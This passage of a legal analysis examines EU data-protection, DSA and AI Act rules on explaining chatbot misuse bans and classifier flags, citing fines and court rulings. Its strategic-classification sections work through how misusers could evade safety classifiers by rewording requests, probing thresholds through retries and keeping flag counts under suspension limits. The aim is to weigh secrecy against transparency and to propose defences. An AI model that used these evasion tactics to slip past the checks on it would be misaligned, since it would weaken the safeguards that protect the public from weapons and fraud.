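German regulators have fined companies for this failure at least twice. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an announcement from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, reports a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose software had rejected several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked for reasons, the company did not give them enough information. The commissioner reduced the fine considerably because the company cooperated and improved its process, and the company accepted it. The fine still made up nearly two thirds of the total amount the office had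 imposed in fines in 2025 by the end of September.

The commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons for those decisions intelligibly. He was announcing a penalty for poor answers and did not suggest that the card refusals themselves were unlawful. An AI provider with a valid exception under Article 22(2) could therefore still be fined for how it replied to a suspended user.

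Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Fine Against Bank for Lack of Transparency About Automated Decision*. The bank's software had rejected a man's credit card application. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not tell him why it considered his credit poor. A suspended AI user who is sent a link to the usage policy gets a similarly general explanation.

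Both cases concerned automated credit refusals, the standard example of an Article 22 decision. An AI provider would first dispute that its restriction was such a decision, so the fines are better evidence of what an explanation must contain than of who is entitled to one. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, rather than a German regulator, would usually lead a case against Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, because each names an Irish company as responsible for its service in the European Economic Area. Users can also sue in their own country's courts.

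Neither route is quick. In the Austrian energy case, according to PPC Land, the complaint dates from 29 August 2024 and the decision from 25 September 2025, almost two years after the supplier had rejected the customer. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, but in February 2025 the courts were still deciding what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

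## How far detection methods may be kept secret

Suppose the suspended user in Case C teaches toxicology. If the provider tells them which features of their conversations raised the classifier's scores, they can explain why a toxicologist writes that way. But a poisoner could use the same information to learn what to leave out next time. The provider can't give a teacher a fuller explanation than it would give a poisoner, because it doesn't yet know which one the user is.

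Providers therefore have a real reason to keep parts of their detection methods secret, much as Uber argued about its fraud checks. But secrecy also shields them from scrutiny, because it is hard to find a company's mistakes when it discloses nothing.

### What a misuser gains from knowing the threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of conflict as a game. One player publishes a classifier, f. The other sees it and may change their features from x to x' before f classifies them, at a cost of c(x, x'). They choose the x' that maximises f(x') − c(x, x'), the value of the result minus the cost of the change.

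"Strategic Classification" opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school announced that it counted books, parents could buy books that no one reads. The count would then stop predicting success, because parents could raise it without their child becoming a better student.

Suppose that getting an answer is worth 1 to a misuser and being blocked is worth 0. Their request scores 0.9, and lowering the score reduces their benefit by 3 per unit, perhaps because a vaguer question gets a less useful answer. If they know that the software blocks everything above 0.7, they can lower the score by 0.2. This reduces their benefit by 0.6 and leaves them with 0.4, so evading the block is still better for them than being blocked.

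If they know only that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, lowering the score by 0.2 still means a loss of 0.6, but it gives them only an even chance of an answer, for an expected gain of 0.5. Lowering the score to 0.5 guarantees an answer, for a gain of 1, but the loss is 1.2. In general, lowering the score by d adds 2.5d to their chance of success and brings a loss of 3d, so the loss from any reduction exceeds the expected gain.

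However, secrecy deters only misusers who value the answer at between 0.6 and 1.2. Those who value it less wouldn't bother even if they knew the threshold, and those who value it more will find it worthwhile to water down the request to 0.5 without knowing the threshold. A determined weapons builder probably values the answer at more than 1.2, though secrecy does force that person to water down the request twice as much as they would if they knew the threshold.

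Keeping the threshold secret also affects innocent users. Suppose a student's harmless question scores 0.75. If she knew that the threshold was 0.7, she could get an answer by rephrasing the question slightly, with an effort of 0.15. If she doesn't know the threshold, she would estimate a 37.5% chance of getting an answer without rephrasing, and by the same calculation, rephrasing isn't worth the effort.

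Instead of keeping its methods secret, a provider can rely on features that are hard to change. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, and note that a spammer can't easily remove a link to malware, because the link is the purpose of the message. If lowering the score by one unit took the misuser 6 units of effort instead of 3, getting below a published threshold of 0.7 would take 1.2 units and no longer be worthwhile.

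The provider could also publish a stricter threshold. At 0.56, evasion would cost 1.02, slightly more than the answer is worth. But the software would then also block every harmless request that scored between 0.56 and 0.7. Hardt and colleagues hope that classifiers built to withstand gaming can sometimes match secret ones, but accept that some problems may require secrecy.

### Retries, audits and unequal mistakes

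The player in this game gets one attempt, whereas a chatbot user can usually try again. If retrying carries no penalty, someone misusing the chatbot can lower the score a little at a time and stop at the first answer that gets through. On average, they will find the threshold after lowering the score by 0.2, which reduces their payoff by 0.6, the same as if the provider had published the threshold. Hardt and colleagues note more generally that information about a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often learn it from the results.

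Keeping a threshold secret is therefore much more useful if failed attempts have consequences, such as flags that lead to a suspension. This also explains why a provider might want to hide the switch to a weaker model in Case B, since a misuser who doesn't notice the switch can't learn from it. That is a serious security argument for hidden restrictions, though they also harm innocent users.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) notes that the basic model also leaves out audit risk. In the example, a misuser who evades the published threshold comes out 0.4 ahead. If there is a one in four chance that an employee later discovers the evasion and imposes a ban that lowers the misuser's payoff by 2, the expected loss is 0.5. Evasion then leaves the misuser worse off on average, even though the threshold is public. Spot checks can therefore provide some of the protection that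 providers seek from secrecy.

The model also treats all mistakes as equally bad, because the player who designs the classifier aims only to be right as often as possible. Missing a request for a nerve agent counts the same as refusing a homework question, so the model can't be used to decide what to keep secret.

### What the GDPR lets a provider withhold

Under recital 63 of the GDPR, a person's access to their data should not harm the rights or freedoms of others, including trade secrets and intellectual property. Under the same recital, protecting these interests should not lead to a refusal to provide any information at all.

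Article 15(4) contains a binding protection for the rights and freedoms of others, but its wording limits only the right to a copy of one's data. The Vienna court in *Dun & Bradstreet*, the case about the refused phone contract, therefore asked whether this limit also applied to explanations under Article 15(1)(h).

Article 23 allows the EU or a member state to restrict these rights by legislation, for purposes that include preventing crime and protecting other people. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. The legislation must also cover matters such as its scope, safeguards against abuse and, where relevant, people's right to know about the restriction. Only a legislature can use Article 23, so a provider can't create the same restriction in its terms of service.

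The Court of Justice of the European Union told the Vienna court that the same balancing exercise applies to explanations. The right to data protection is not absolute, and wherever possible a company should inform the person in a way that does not infringe anyone else's rights. If the company believes that part of the explanation is a trade secret or contains other people's data, it must give that part to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see.

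The judges also held that a member state can't fix the result of a case-by-case assessment in advance. Austrian law had done so by denying people access to their data, as a rule, if this would compromise a business or trade secret. If a parliament may not do this, a provider that tells every banned user "for security reasons, we cannot share further details" has a weak legal argument.

The judgment does not make clear when the provider must hand over the secret. On a literal reading, the provider must do so whenever it withholds something. A provider that suspended 1,000 Europeans a day and withheld a detail from one in ten of them would then have to send the regulator 100 files a day, which no regulator could examine properly. A duty that arose only once a user complained or sued would be more workable. Under that rule, the provider should at least tell users that it has left something out.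 Article 12(4) already requires a controller that does not act on a request to give its reasons within a month and to mention the right to complain to a regulator or go to court.

Disclosing a detection method to a regulator is less risky than it may sound, because Article 54 of the GDPR binds the regulator's staff to professional secrecy, even after they leave the job. Secrecy is a little harder to keep in court. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets a judge limit documents to a small group of people, but the group must include at least one person from each side, as well as their lawyers.

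The directive's procedure works when the two sides are competing manufacturers. In a dispute over misuse, the person on the other side may be the one who should not see the document. The procedure does not directly govern such disputes, and a court could instead have an independent expert examine the classifier, much as the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed to know.

### Trade secrets or potential victims?

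Companies tend to call their detection methods trade secrets. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, information qualifies only if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A classifier's internal parameters and training examples probably qualify, since a rival that obtained them could save much work. The rule that a user broke does not qualify, because the provider publishes its rules.

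Whether the threshold qualifies as a trade secret is less certain. The number 0.7 is of little use to a rival because it means nothing outside the provider's system. The provider could argue that disclosure would still harm its business, and a recital to the Trade Secrets Directive supports a broad view of commercial value. But even if the provider wins that argument, trade secrecy is only one factor in the balancing test. Recital 35 states that the directive should not affect people's right of access to their data.

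I think a provider has a better defence than trade secrecy when the subject is dangerous. Recital 63 protects the rights of others generally and mentions trade secrets only as an example. Those others include people whom a misuser might poison or defraud. This defence fits the real reason for the secrecy, and its strength rightly varies with the danger, from very strong for nerve agents to rather weak for bulk advertising. A non-profit provider with no commercial secrets could use it too.

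Nobody can name the potential victims of a disclosure in advance, so a provider could invoke them to justify withholding almost anything. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence that the particular disclosure would make harm more likely. The provider could ask one group of testers to try to get past the classifier with the full explanation and another group to try without it. If the first group succeeded 60 times in 100 and the second 15, the provider would have a good case for withholding the explanation, but it would have almost no case if the figures were 17 and 15.

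### The banned player and the anti-cheat log

The closest ruling, the Danish Data Protection Agency's *Complaint about the right to access* (2022), concerns a player whom the online game company Reto-Moto had banned for cheating. The company told him why it had banned him and when he had cheated. When he asked for all his data, it withheld its anti-cheat records, a technical log that included information about the software he had used to cheat. The company argued that disclosing these records would reveal how players could cheat and how its detection worked, which would harm the company and other players.

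The player replied that cheaters regularly defeated such software anyway, and that the company would keep updating it. This is a good argument, because a secret that will soon be out of date needs less protection. It applies to AI classifiers too, but retraining one can take weeks, and a provider would not want a leaked weakness in a biology classifier to remain open that long.

The regulator found that the company's interest in hiding how it identified cheating outweighed the player's interest in seeing the anti-cheat records. But it reprimanded the company for withholding chat messages the player had sent or received, since he already knew what they said. An AI user's own conversations are much the same, so a provider would struggle to justify withholding them.

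This ruling gives AI providers only limited help. It applied a section of Danish law that allows secrecy when essential private interests override the person's interest. According to the law's preparatory documents, there must be an obvious danger of harm. The case was about copies of data, and the regulator did not consider whether the ban was an Article 22 decision that required an explanation. The ruling came two and a half years before *Dun & Bradstreet* and does not record that anyone at the regulator examined the log. Today the company would have to show the regulator the log.

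European regulators used a similar example in their 2022 draft guidelines on the right of access. A gaming platform bans a player for using third-party software to cheat. The platform may keep secret how its anti-cheat software works, but should disclose an overview of the log, the date and time of the cheating, and the fact that it detected third-party software. The player can then check whether the platform has its facts right.

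The *Joint ISFE-EGDF Reply to the Public Consultation on the EDPB's Guidelines 01/22*, from two video games trade associations, objects that even much of this detail could reveal how the detection works. The associations also wanted companies to be able to refuse malicious requests, because players use the right of access to attack companies' systems or to press them into lifting bans. Under the draft guidelines, companies should consider what a person requests and not why. This means users don't have to prove their innocence before they can see the evidence, but it leaves companies to deal with bad faith by limiting what they disclose to everyone.

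### SyRI and the hidden risk model

Governments had similar disputes over secret detection before AI providers did. SyRI, a Dutch system, combined up to 17 broad categories of data from several public bodies to find people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The software gave a person points for each risk indicator, with more points for less likely indicators. If the total exceeded a set cut-off, the software produced a potential match for officials to examine. Apart from the subject matter, this scoring method is very close to the flag count in Case C.

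The Dutch state refused to disclose SyRI's indicators or risk model because citizens could then adjust their conduct, and it would not show them to the judges either. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software. They did not see how someone could defend themselves against a risk report without knowing how the system had produced it. They were also concerned about discrimination, since the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem" districts, and nobody outside could tell whether the model linked fraud with poverty or an immigrant background.

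The court accepted that fighting fraud could in principle justify such a system. It struck the legislation down because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough for its interference with private life to be proportionate. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the government did not appeal, so the judgment is final.

The ruling leaves more room for secrecy than its outcome suggests. The judges objected to the lack of insight into the model, "or at least" to the lack of legal safeguards to compensate for it. An independent body that examined each project in advance might have been such a safeguard. An AI provider could similarly let an outside auditor test its classifier for bias and publish the results without revealing what triggers it.

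SyRI does not bind AI providers directly. The court decided the case under the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, which limits what states may do, and expressly left open whether Article 22 applied. But it found that a risk report had a similarly significant effect on the person it described, even if no investigation followed. A user whose account has a long-lasting flag but no restriction could cite that finding, although a secret government report that police and prosecutors may request is much more serious than a flag on a chatbot account.

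### Understanding the criteria without seeing them

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with secret criteria for screening air passengers. EU law requires special national units to check passengers' booking data against set criteria to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Publishing the criteria would help those people evade the checks, but the checks also produce a substantial number of false matches.

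The judges held that when an authority takes a decision about a passenger, it need not reveal the criteria or the software that applies them. But it must make sure that the passenger can understand how they work well enough to decide whether to go to court. If the passenger does go to court, the court hearing the case must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the software works. The passenger must be able to examine them too, except where State security is at risk.

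A user can understand a classifier's criteria without knowing them in full detail. A provider could tell a suspended user that its classifier is designed to detect attempts to turn knowledge about a toxin into a usable method of poisoning someone, and that questions about doses, concealment and delivery raise the score more together than any of them does alone. This would let a crime writer see why the questions were flagged, without giving a poisoner a list of phrases to avoid or the score for each.

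The second stage is harder for an AI provider. A private company would struggle to claim that a chatbot ban concerned State security, so under this standard the user would eventually see the criteria. *Dun & Bradstreet*, the judgment that applies to private companies under Article 15, is more flexible because it lets the court or regulator decide how much the person sees. The passenger case interprets a directive for public authorities, but a user could still cite it to argue that a court should not reject their claim based on evidence they had no chance to answer.

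The judges also held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human review. Article 22 contains no such requirement, but the judges' reason is still relevant. They found that it may be impossible to learn why opaque software produced a match, which leaves the person with no effective way to challenge it. A provider that doesn't know why its neural classifier flagged a sentence can hardly call the reason a trade secret, and a confidentiality order won't supply the missing explanation.

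### Five disclosures from safest to riskiest

Some parts of an explanation are more useful to a misuser than others. The table ranks five parts for Case C, starting with the safest to disclose. The last column gives my reading of how the balance would usually come out, which is not a rule from any judgment.

| Disclosure | Value to an innocent user | Value to a misuser | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
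| The rule broken | Shows what the accusation is | Almost none, because the rules are public | Disclose |
| The conversations concerned | Lets them supply context or report a stolen account | Little, because they wrote them | Disclose |
| The data used | Exposes wrong or irrelevant data | May show how the provider links accounts | Disclose, with rare exceptions |
| The threshold | Shows how close the decision was | Shows how much misuse the provider will tolerate | Depends on the subject |
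| The triggering features | Lets them answer the precise suspicion | Shows how to reword a request | For dangerous subjects, show only the regulator or court |

A provider gains practically no security by withholding from a user the rule they allegedly broke or the conversations that were flagged. Someone who sent 40 messages about explosives already knows what they were about. Withholding this information is most likely to harm a user whose account was used by a thief, because that user would not know what they were accused of.

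It is harder to say how much a provider may keep secret about the data used. *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an explanation from which users can tell which of their data the software used, so providers should normally disclose this. However, if the software suspended an account because it shared a payment card with an account that the provider had already banned, disclosing the reason would show a persistent fraudster that they need another card. It would also let an innocent person explain that the card belongs to their brother. A provider might describe this signal as "a link to another account" and give the details to the regulator if the user complained.

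Knowing the threshold can help a misuser evade a system that counts flags. In the earlier example, eight flags within 60 days lead to a suspension. Suppose the classifier has an independent 95% chance of blocking and flagging each dangerous request. A misuser who knows the limit can avoid suspension by stopping after seven flags and waiting for the next period. This gives them a 30% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer in each 60-day period, and an 88% chance over the six periods in a year.

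There are better remedies than secrecy. The provider could have an employee review an account after its first flag for a serious subject, and apply the limit of eight flags only to minor breaches. Publishing the limit would then do little harm. The provider could also vary the limit at random between, say, six and ten, and tell a suspended user how many flags they had received. The user would still know how many objections to prepare, but other people would learn only that this number of flags had been enough once.

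The features that trigger a classifier are the most dangerous to disclose because anyone can use the information. If a user posts online that the classifier reacts to a certain combination of words, every other misuser can avoid that combination. The risk also depends on whether a person can change the feature without changing what they intend to do.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. This suits credit scoring better than misuse detection. A borrower who learns that lower debts would have produced a better score can pay off some debt and become a safer borrower. But someone seeking a poison who learns that a politer tone would have produced a lower risk score can disguise the same request by rewording it politely. The judges did not insist on this kind of explanation, so a provider can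 use another that is equally clear.

The provider can be more open in Case E than in the other cases. If it refuses the security researcher because it could not confirm their employment, it can say so. An honest applicant will then send a contract or a client's reference, while a dishonest one has to forge a record that the provider can check with a third party, which takes effort and might fail. Publishing the criteria could also save work, since unsuitable applicants might not apply. However, the provider can reasonably keep secret how it detects forged documents.

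### Weighing one evader against ten innocent users

Secrecy is most justified where evading the classifier once could kill many people, because nobody can take back a working recipe for a pathogen, whereas a wrongly suspended user can recover an account later. The provider also can't stop a user from sharing an explanation, and may need weeks to retrain the classifier after a leak. Under those conditions, it is reasonable to make an innocent toxicologist appeal with only a general description of the classifier, as long as an employee who has seen the details reviews the appeal.

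The argument for openness is that secrecy hides mistakes. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK an explanation that apparently contradicted the real decision, and a court discovered this only because it looked beyond the company's account. In SyRI, nobody outside the government could tell whether the system discriminated. Users who get no details can't point out errors, and a provider has little incentive to search for errors that its users can't see.

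The number of innocent users matters too. In the earlier example, a classifier flagged 950 misusers and 9,999 innocent people. Suppose one extra detail in the explanation would help a tenth of each group, so that about 1,000 innocent people would win appeals they would otherwise lose and 95 misusers would avoid the next ban. The provider should disclose the detail if the 95 were sending spam, but not if even one of them was likely to build a weapon with the model's help.

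The argument for keeping the triggers secret gets stronger as classifiers become more accurate. After the second automated check in that example, 855 misusers and about 500 innocent people remained flagged. The same detail would then help 86 misusers and only 50 innocent people. But innocent people who are still flagged would find it harder to be believed, because a regulator or reviewer will be more inclined to assume that the classifier is right. They would depend even more on someone independent having examined the information withheld from them.

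## Protections that apply when Article 22 does not

A user whose restriction falls outside Article 22 does not have that article's rights to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. The GDPR's other rights still apply, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) or the AI Act may add to them.

### Seeing the flags

The right of access doesn't depend on Article 22, so users can ask for their flags and scores even while their account is open. The provider must also say what it uses them for, how long it expects to keep them and who has received them. In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the CJEU held that people can normally demand the recipients' actual names. The pupil in Case D could therefore learn whether the provider had sent its flag to anyone besides the tutoring company.

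Controllers may refuse excessive requests, and the EU's governments have discussed letting them refuse abusive ones too. The April 2026 draft described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus): Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) refers to an "abusive intention". A banned user who wants evidence for an appeal should have little trouble showing they have no such intention.

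### When is a suspicion inaccurate?

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose it serves, and Article 16 lets people have inaccurate data corrected. However, the GDPR does not define what accuracy means for a prediction.

The CJEU addressed a similar question in *Nowak* (2017), which concerned a trainee accountant's exam script. A candidate can't use data protection law to correct wrong answers, because the script is supposed to show what the candidate knew. But the data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two scripts, or if the examiner's comments did not record what the examiner thought. In an example from WP251, the EU regulators' guidance, software places a patient in a group likely to develop heart disease. The prediction is not necessarily wrong even if the patient never develops it, but the patient may add a statement to the record.

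For a misuse flag, the answer depends on what the entry claims:

| Entry in the user's record | When it is inaccurate |
|---|---|
| "Scored 0.83 on 3 September" | The text was someone else's, or the software recorded the wrong number |
| "83% likely to be a misuser" | Far fewer than 83% of people with that score are misusers |
| "Sought help to make a weapon" | The user did not |

A provider will prefer to defend the first kind of entry, which stays true even if the user is a toxicology teacher. But a provider that suspends people because of such entries is using them as evidence of misuse, and whether data is accurate depends on the purpose it is used for. In the earlier example with 10 million users, only 8.7% of flagged users were misusers. If the provider labelled every flagged user a "probable misuser", the label would be wrong for the group as a whole, and a user could point this out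 without proving anything about themselves. No court appears to have ruled on this argument.

Providers must also keep data up to date where necessary. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which cut switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. If stored flags followed the same pattern, the new version would not flag about 85 of every 100 conversations that the old one had flagged. A provider that still counted the old flags towards a suspension would be relying on results it knew to be poor. It should rescore those conversations or delete the flags. When it overturns a ban on appeal, it should also correct the flags behind the ban, or they may contribute to another one.

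The Future of Privacy Forum reports that Italy's regulator fined the delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodinho for not verifying the accuracy of their automated decisions about riders or of the data used to make them. Article 22(3) does not explicitly require such checks.

While the provider verifies a disputed flag, Article 18 lets the user demand that the provider store the flag without using it. If a user disputes three of seven flags, the software should count only the other four until the provider has checked the disputed ones. The provider may still use a disputed flag to protect other people's rights, an exception that fits a flag for suspected poisoning much better than one for spam.

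### Objecting to the scoring

Under Article 21, people can object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to processing that rests on a legitimate interest. The provider must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or it needs the data for legal claims. This right covers much of OpenAI's and Google's misuse detection, but not processing that OpenAI carries out under a legal obligation.

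The toxicology teacher has a good reason to object, because ordinary coursework keeps triggering flags. The provider could probably continue to block dangerous chemistry answers, since the risk to other people is a compelling ground, but adding every block to the teacher's permanent record would be harder to justify. An objection might therefore protect the teacher's account by removing the flags, even if the blocks stayed in place.

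The GDPR also requires all processing to be fair. According to the EDPB, this rules out processing that is unjustifiably harmful, discriminatory, unexpected or misleading. A hidden switch to a weaker model, as in Case B, may well be unfair even if its effect is too small for Article 22 to apply, because the user believes they are getting the model they pay for. A single user would find such a vague standard hard to enforce, but a regulator can order a provider to change a practice that affects thousands.

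None of these rights requires a provider to reopen an account. Deleting a flag may remove the provider's stated reason for a ban, but whether the user gets the account back is mostly a matter of contract.

### Is a chatbot a hosting service or an online platform?

Article 17 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store users' information at their request, to give reasons for restrictions. Article 20, on complaints, applies only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. Small firms that run platforms are exempt from Article 20. Both articles protect companies as well as people, so they could help a software firm that has no rights under the GDPR.

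Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because users expect to return to old conversations and so implicitly ask OpenAI to store their prompts. They also report the opposing view of Hacker and colleagues that, because the model writes the text, a chatbot is even further from a neutral host than a website that promotes its users' content.

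Lorente and Gardhouse accept that the model's answers don't qualify, so they rely on the prompts instead. The prompts are enough for Article 17, which concerns restrictions on users because of information they provided. The argument works well for saved chats but is weaker for temporary ones, because the user has chosen not to have a lasting record.

A private conversation does not reach the public, so it can't make a chatbot an online platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think that chats shared by link don't make it one yet either, but that public GPTs do. These are customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish for others to find. A provider could reply that a gallery of these GPTs is a minor and purely ancillary feature of its chatbot, and the DSA's definition of an online platform excludes such features.

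Under a recital to the DSA, when a company offers several services, each set of rules covers only the services it was written for. A user therefore has a good claim to the DSA's Article 20 complaint procedure if OpenAI removes their public GPT, but a much weaker one if it bans them because of private prompts.

An interface that developers use to send requests to a model is less likely to be a hosting service, unless it also stores files or conversations for them. In Case D, the tutoring app itself may be a hosting service if it keeps pupils' chats. The developer would then have to give the pupil reasons for closing the account.

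The companies don't describe their own position very precisely. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function and public GPTs, and says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20. Anthropic accepts that the DSA covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai. These probably include web search, since Anthropic's overview describes blocking web addresses through an outside search provider. Google's *European Union Digital Services Act Resolution Options* limits outside dispute settlement to certain services that count as online platforms and certain types of restriction.

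### What Articles 17 and 20 require

Where Article 17 applies, the provider must give clear and specific reasons by the time the restriction starts, if it has the user's contact details. It must state:

- what it has restricted and for how long;
- the facts it relied on;
- whether software found the content or helped to make the decision;
- which law or term the content broke, and why;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

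The user doesn't have to ask for these reasons or show that the effect was significant. OpenAI says in *Transparency & content moderation* that it "may" notify users with reasons, which is less than the law requires where the article applies.

Article 17 applies only if the provider imposed the restriction because it found that the user's information was illegal or broke its terms. A ban for flagged prompts meets that condition, but a ban for signing up from an unsupported country probably doesn't. A single refusal, as in Case A, is hardly a suspension of the service, though weeks on a weaker model might count as a partial suspension. The researcher in Case E can't use Article 17 because the provider has only declined to give them something new.

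Article 20 of the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the user did nothing wrong, the platform must reverse its decision. A platform may use software alone to ban someone, but it can't reject the complaint that way, because qualified staff must supervise the outcome. Supervision could require less of staff than human intervention does under the GDPR. For example, a platform might argue that it is enough for an employee to oversee a batch of draft decisions.

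OpenAI says in its report for 2024 that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. It also says that software counts each account's violations and sends warnings, while the violations that may lead to termination typically come from manual review. If this is still true, many ChatGPT bans involve people both in finding violations and in reviewing appeals, which weakens an Article 22 claim.

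Users of online platforms can also take a dispute to an outside body, whose decisions are not binding. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, writes in Tech Policy Press that when it asks for the content behind an account suspension, platforms are usually "unable or unwilling" to provide it. An outside body would face the same problem if an AI provider considered a conversation too dangerous to share.

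### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT search averaged 185.6 million in the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic said its own EU figure was well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

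Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU* quotes the Commission's description of ChatGPT as "a hybrid service". Tech Policy Press reported that OpenAI did not contest it. But designation as a search engine does not make ChatGPT an online platform, so it gives banned users no new right to complain under Article 20. The designation also doesn't settle the dispute over hosting, although Lorente and Gardhouse argue that all search engines are hosting services.

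From January 2027, OpenAI must meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to fundamental rights. Frequent wrongful bans could be such a risk. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but they see a case for treating it as a "related system" that OpenAI must assess even without designation. They also note that approved researchers will be able to request data, which might reveal patterns in bans that no single user could see.

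Article 14 of the DSA already requires every intermediary service, including search engines of any size, to enforce its terms about users' information diligently, objectively and proportionately. Those terms must also describe the service's use of algorithms and human review.

### Could a misuse classifier be "high-risk" under the AI Act?

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human made the final decision. The right applies when the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

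The right covers only listed systems because the Act places its heaviest duties on uses that legislators considered especially dangerous, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that the Commission's draft list omitted content moderation, and the final list omits it too. An ordinary misuse classifier is therefore not high-risk, even if it closes many accounts.

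The same technology could become high-risk if someone intended it for a listed use. An employer might use misuse flags to monitor and evaluate its staff, or a university might use them to detect cheating in exams. The pupil in Case D would struggle to rely on the list, because it covers admission to educational institutions and a tutoring app probably isn't one. In Case E, the relevant heading mentions access to self-employment, but the uses listed under it concern recruiting and managing workers, not selling them tools.

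In June 2026, members of the European Parliament voted to postpone parts of the Act (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The main rules for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products moved to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on its wording it has arguably applied since 2 August 2026. But it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that nobody can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

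### Business users who sell through an AI service

The EU's platform-to-business regulation of 2019 protects companies that reach consumers through an online intermediary. Article 4 requires the intermediary to give reasons when it restricts or suspends a business, and normally to give 30 days' notice before it ends its whole service to that business. Article 11 requires all but small intermediaries to have a complaints system.

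The regulation doesn't cover a developer's loss of paid access to a model, because the developer sells the resulting app elsewhere. It could cover a marketplace inside a chatbot where businesses offer paid apps or agents to consumers. Even there, the marketplace may withhold its reasons if it removes a business for repeatedly breaking its terms.

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would repeal most of the regulation. Under the April draft described by the Council of the EU, Articles 4 and 11 would stay in force until the end of 2032. The proposal is not yet law, so both articles still apply.

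### The laws compared

| Law | Who is protected | What triggers the right | What reasons are owed | Must a person review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR outside Article 22 | Living people | The provider processes their data | A copy of their flags, with purposes and recipients, on request | No |
| DSA Article 17 | People and companies using a hosting service | A restriction because of information they provided | The facts, the rule broken and the role of software | No |
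| DSA Article 20 | People and companies using an online platform | A complaint about such a restriction | A reasoned decision on the complaint | Yes, qualified staff must supervise |
| AI Act Article 86 | People affected by a listed high-risk system | A decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| Platform-to-business Articles 4 and 11 | Businesses selling to consumers through an intermediary | Restriction, suspension or termination | The specific facts and grounds, except for some repeat offenders | Not expressly |
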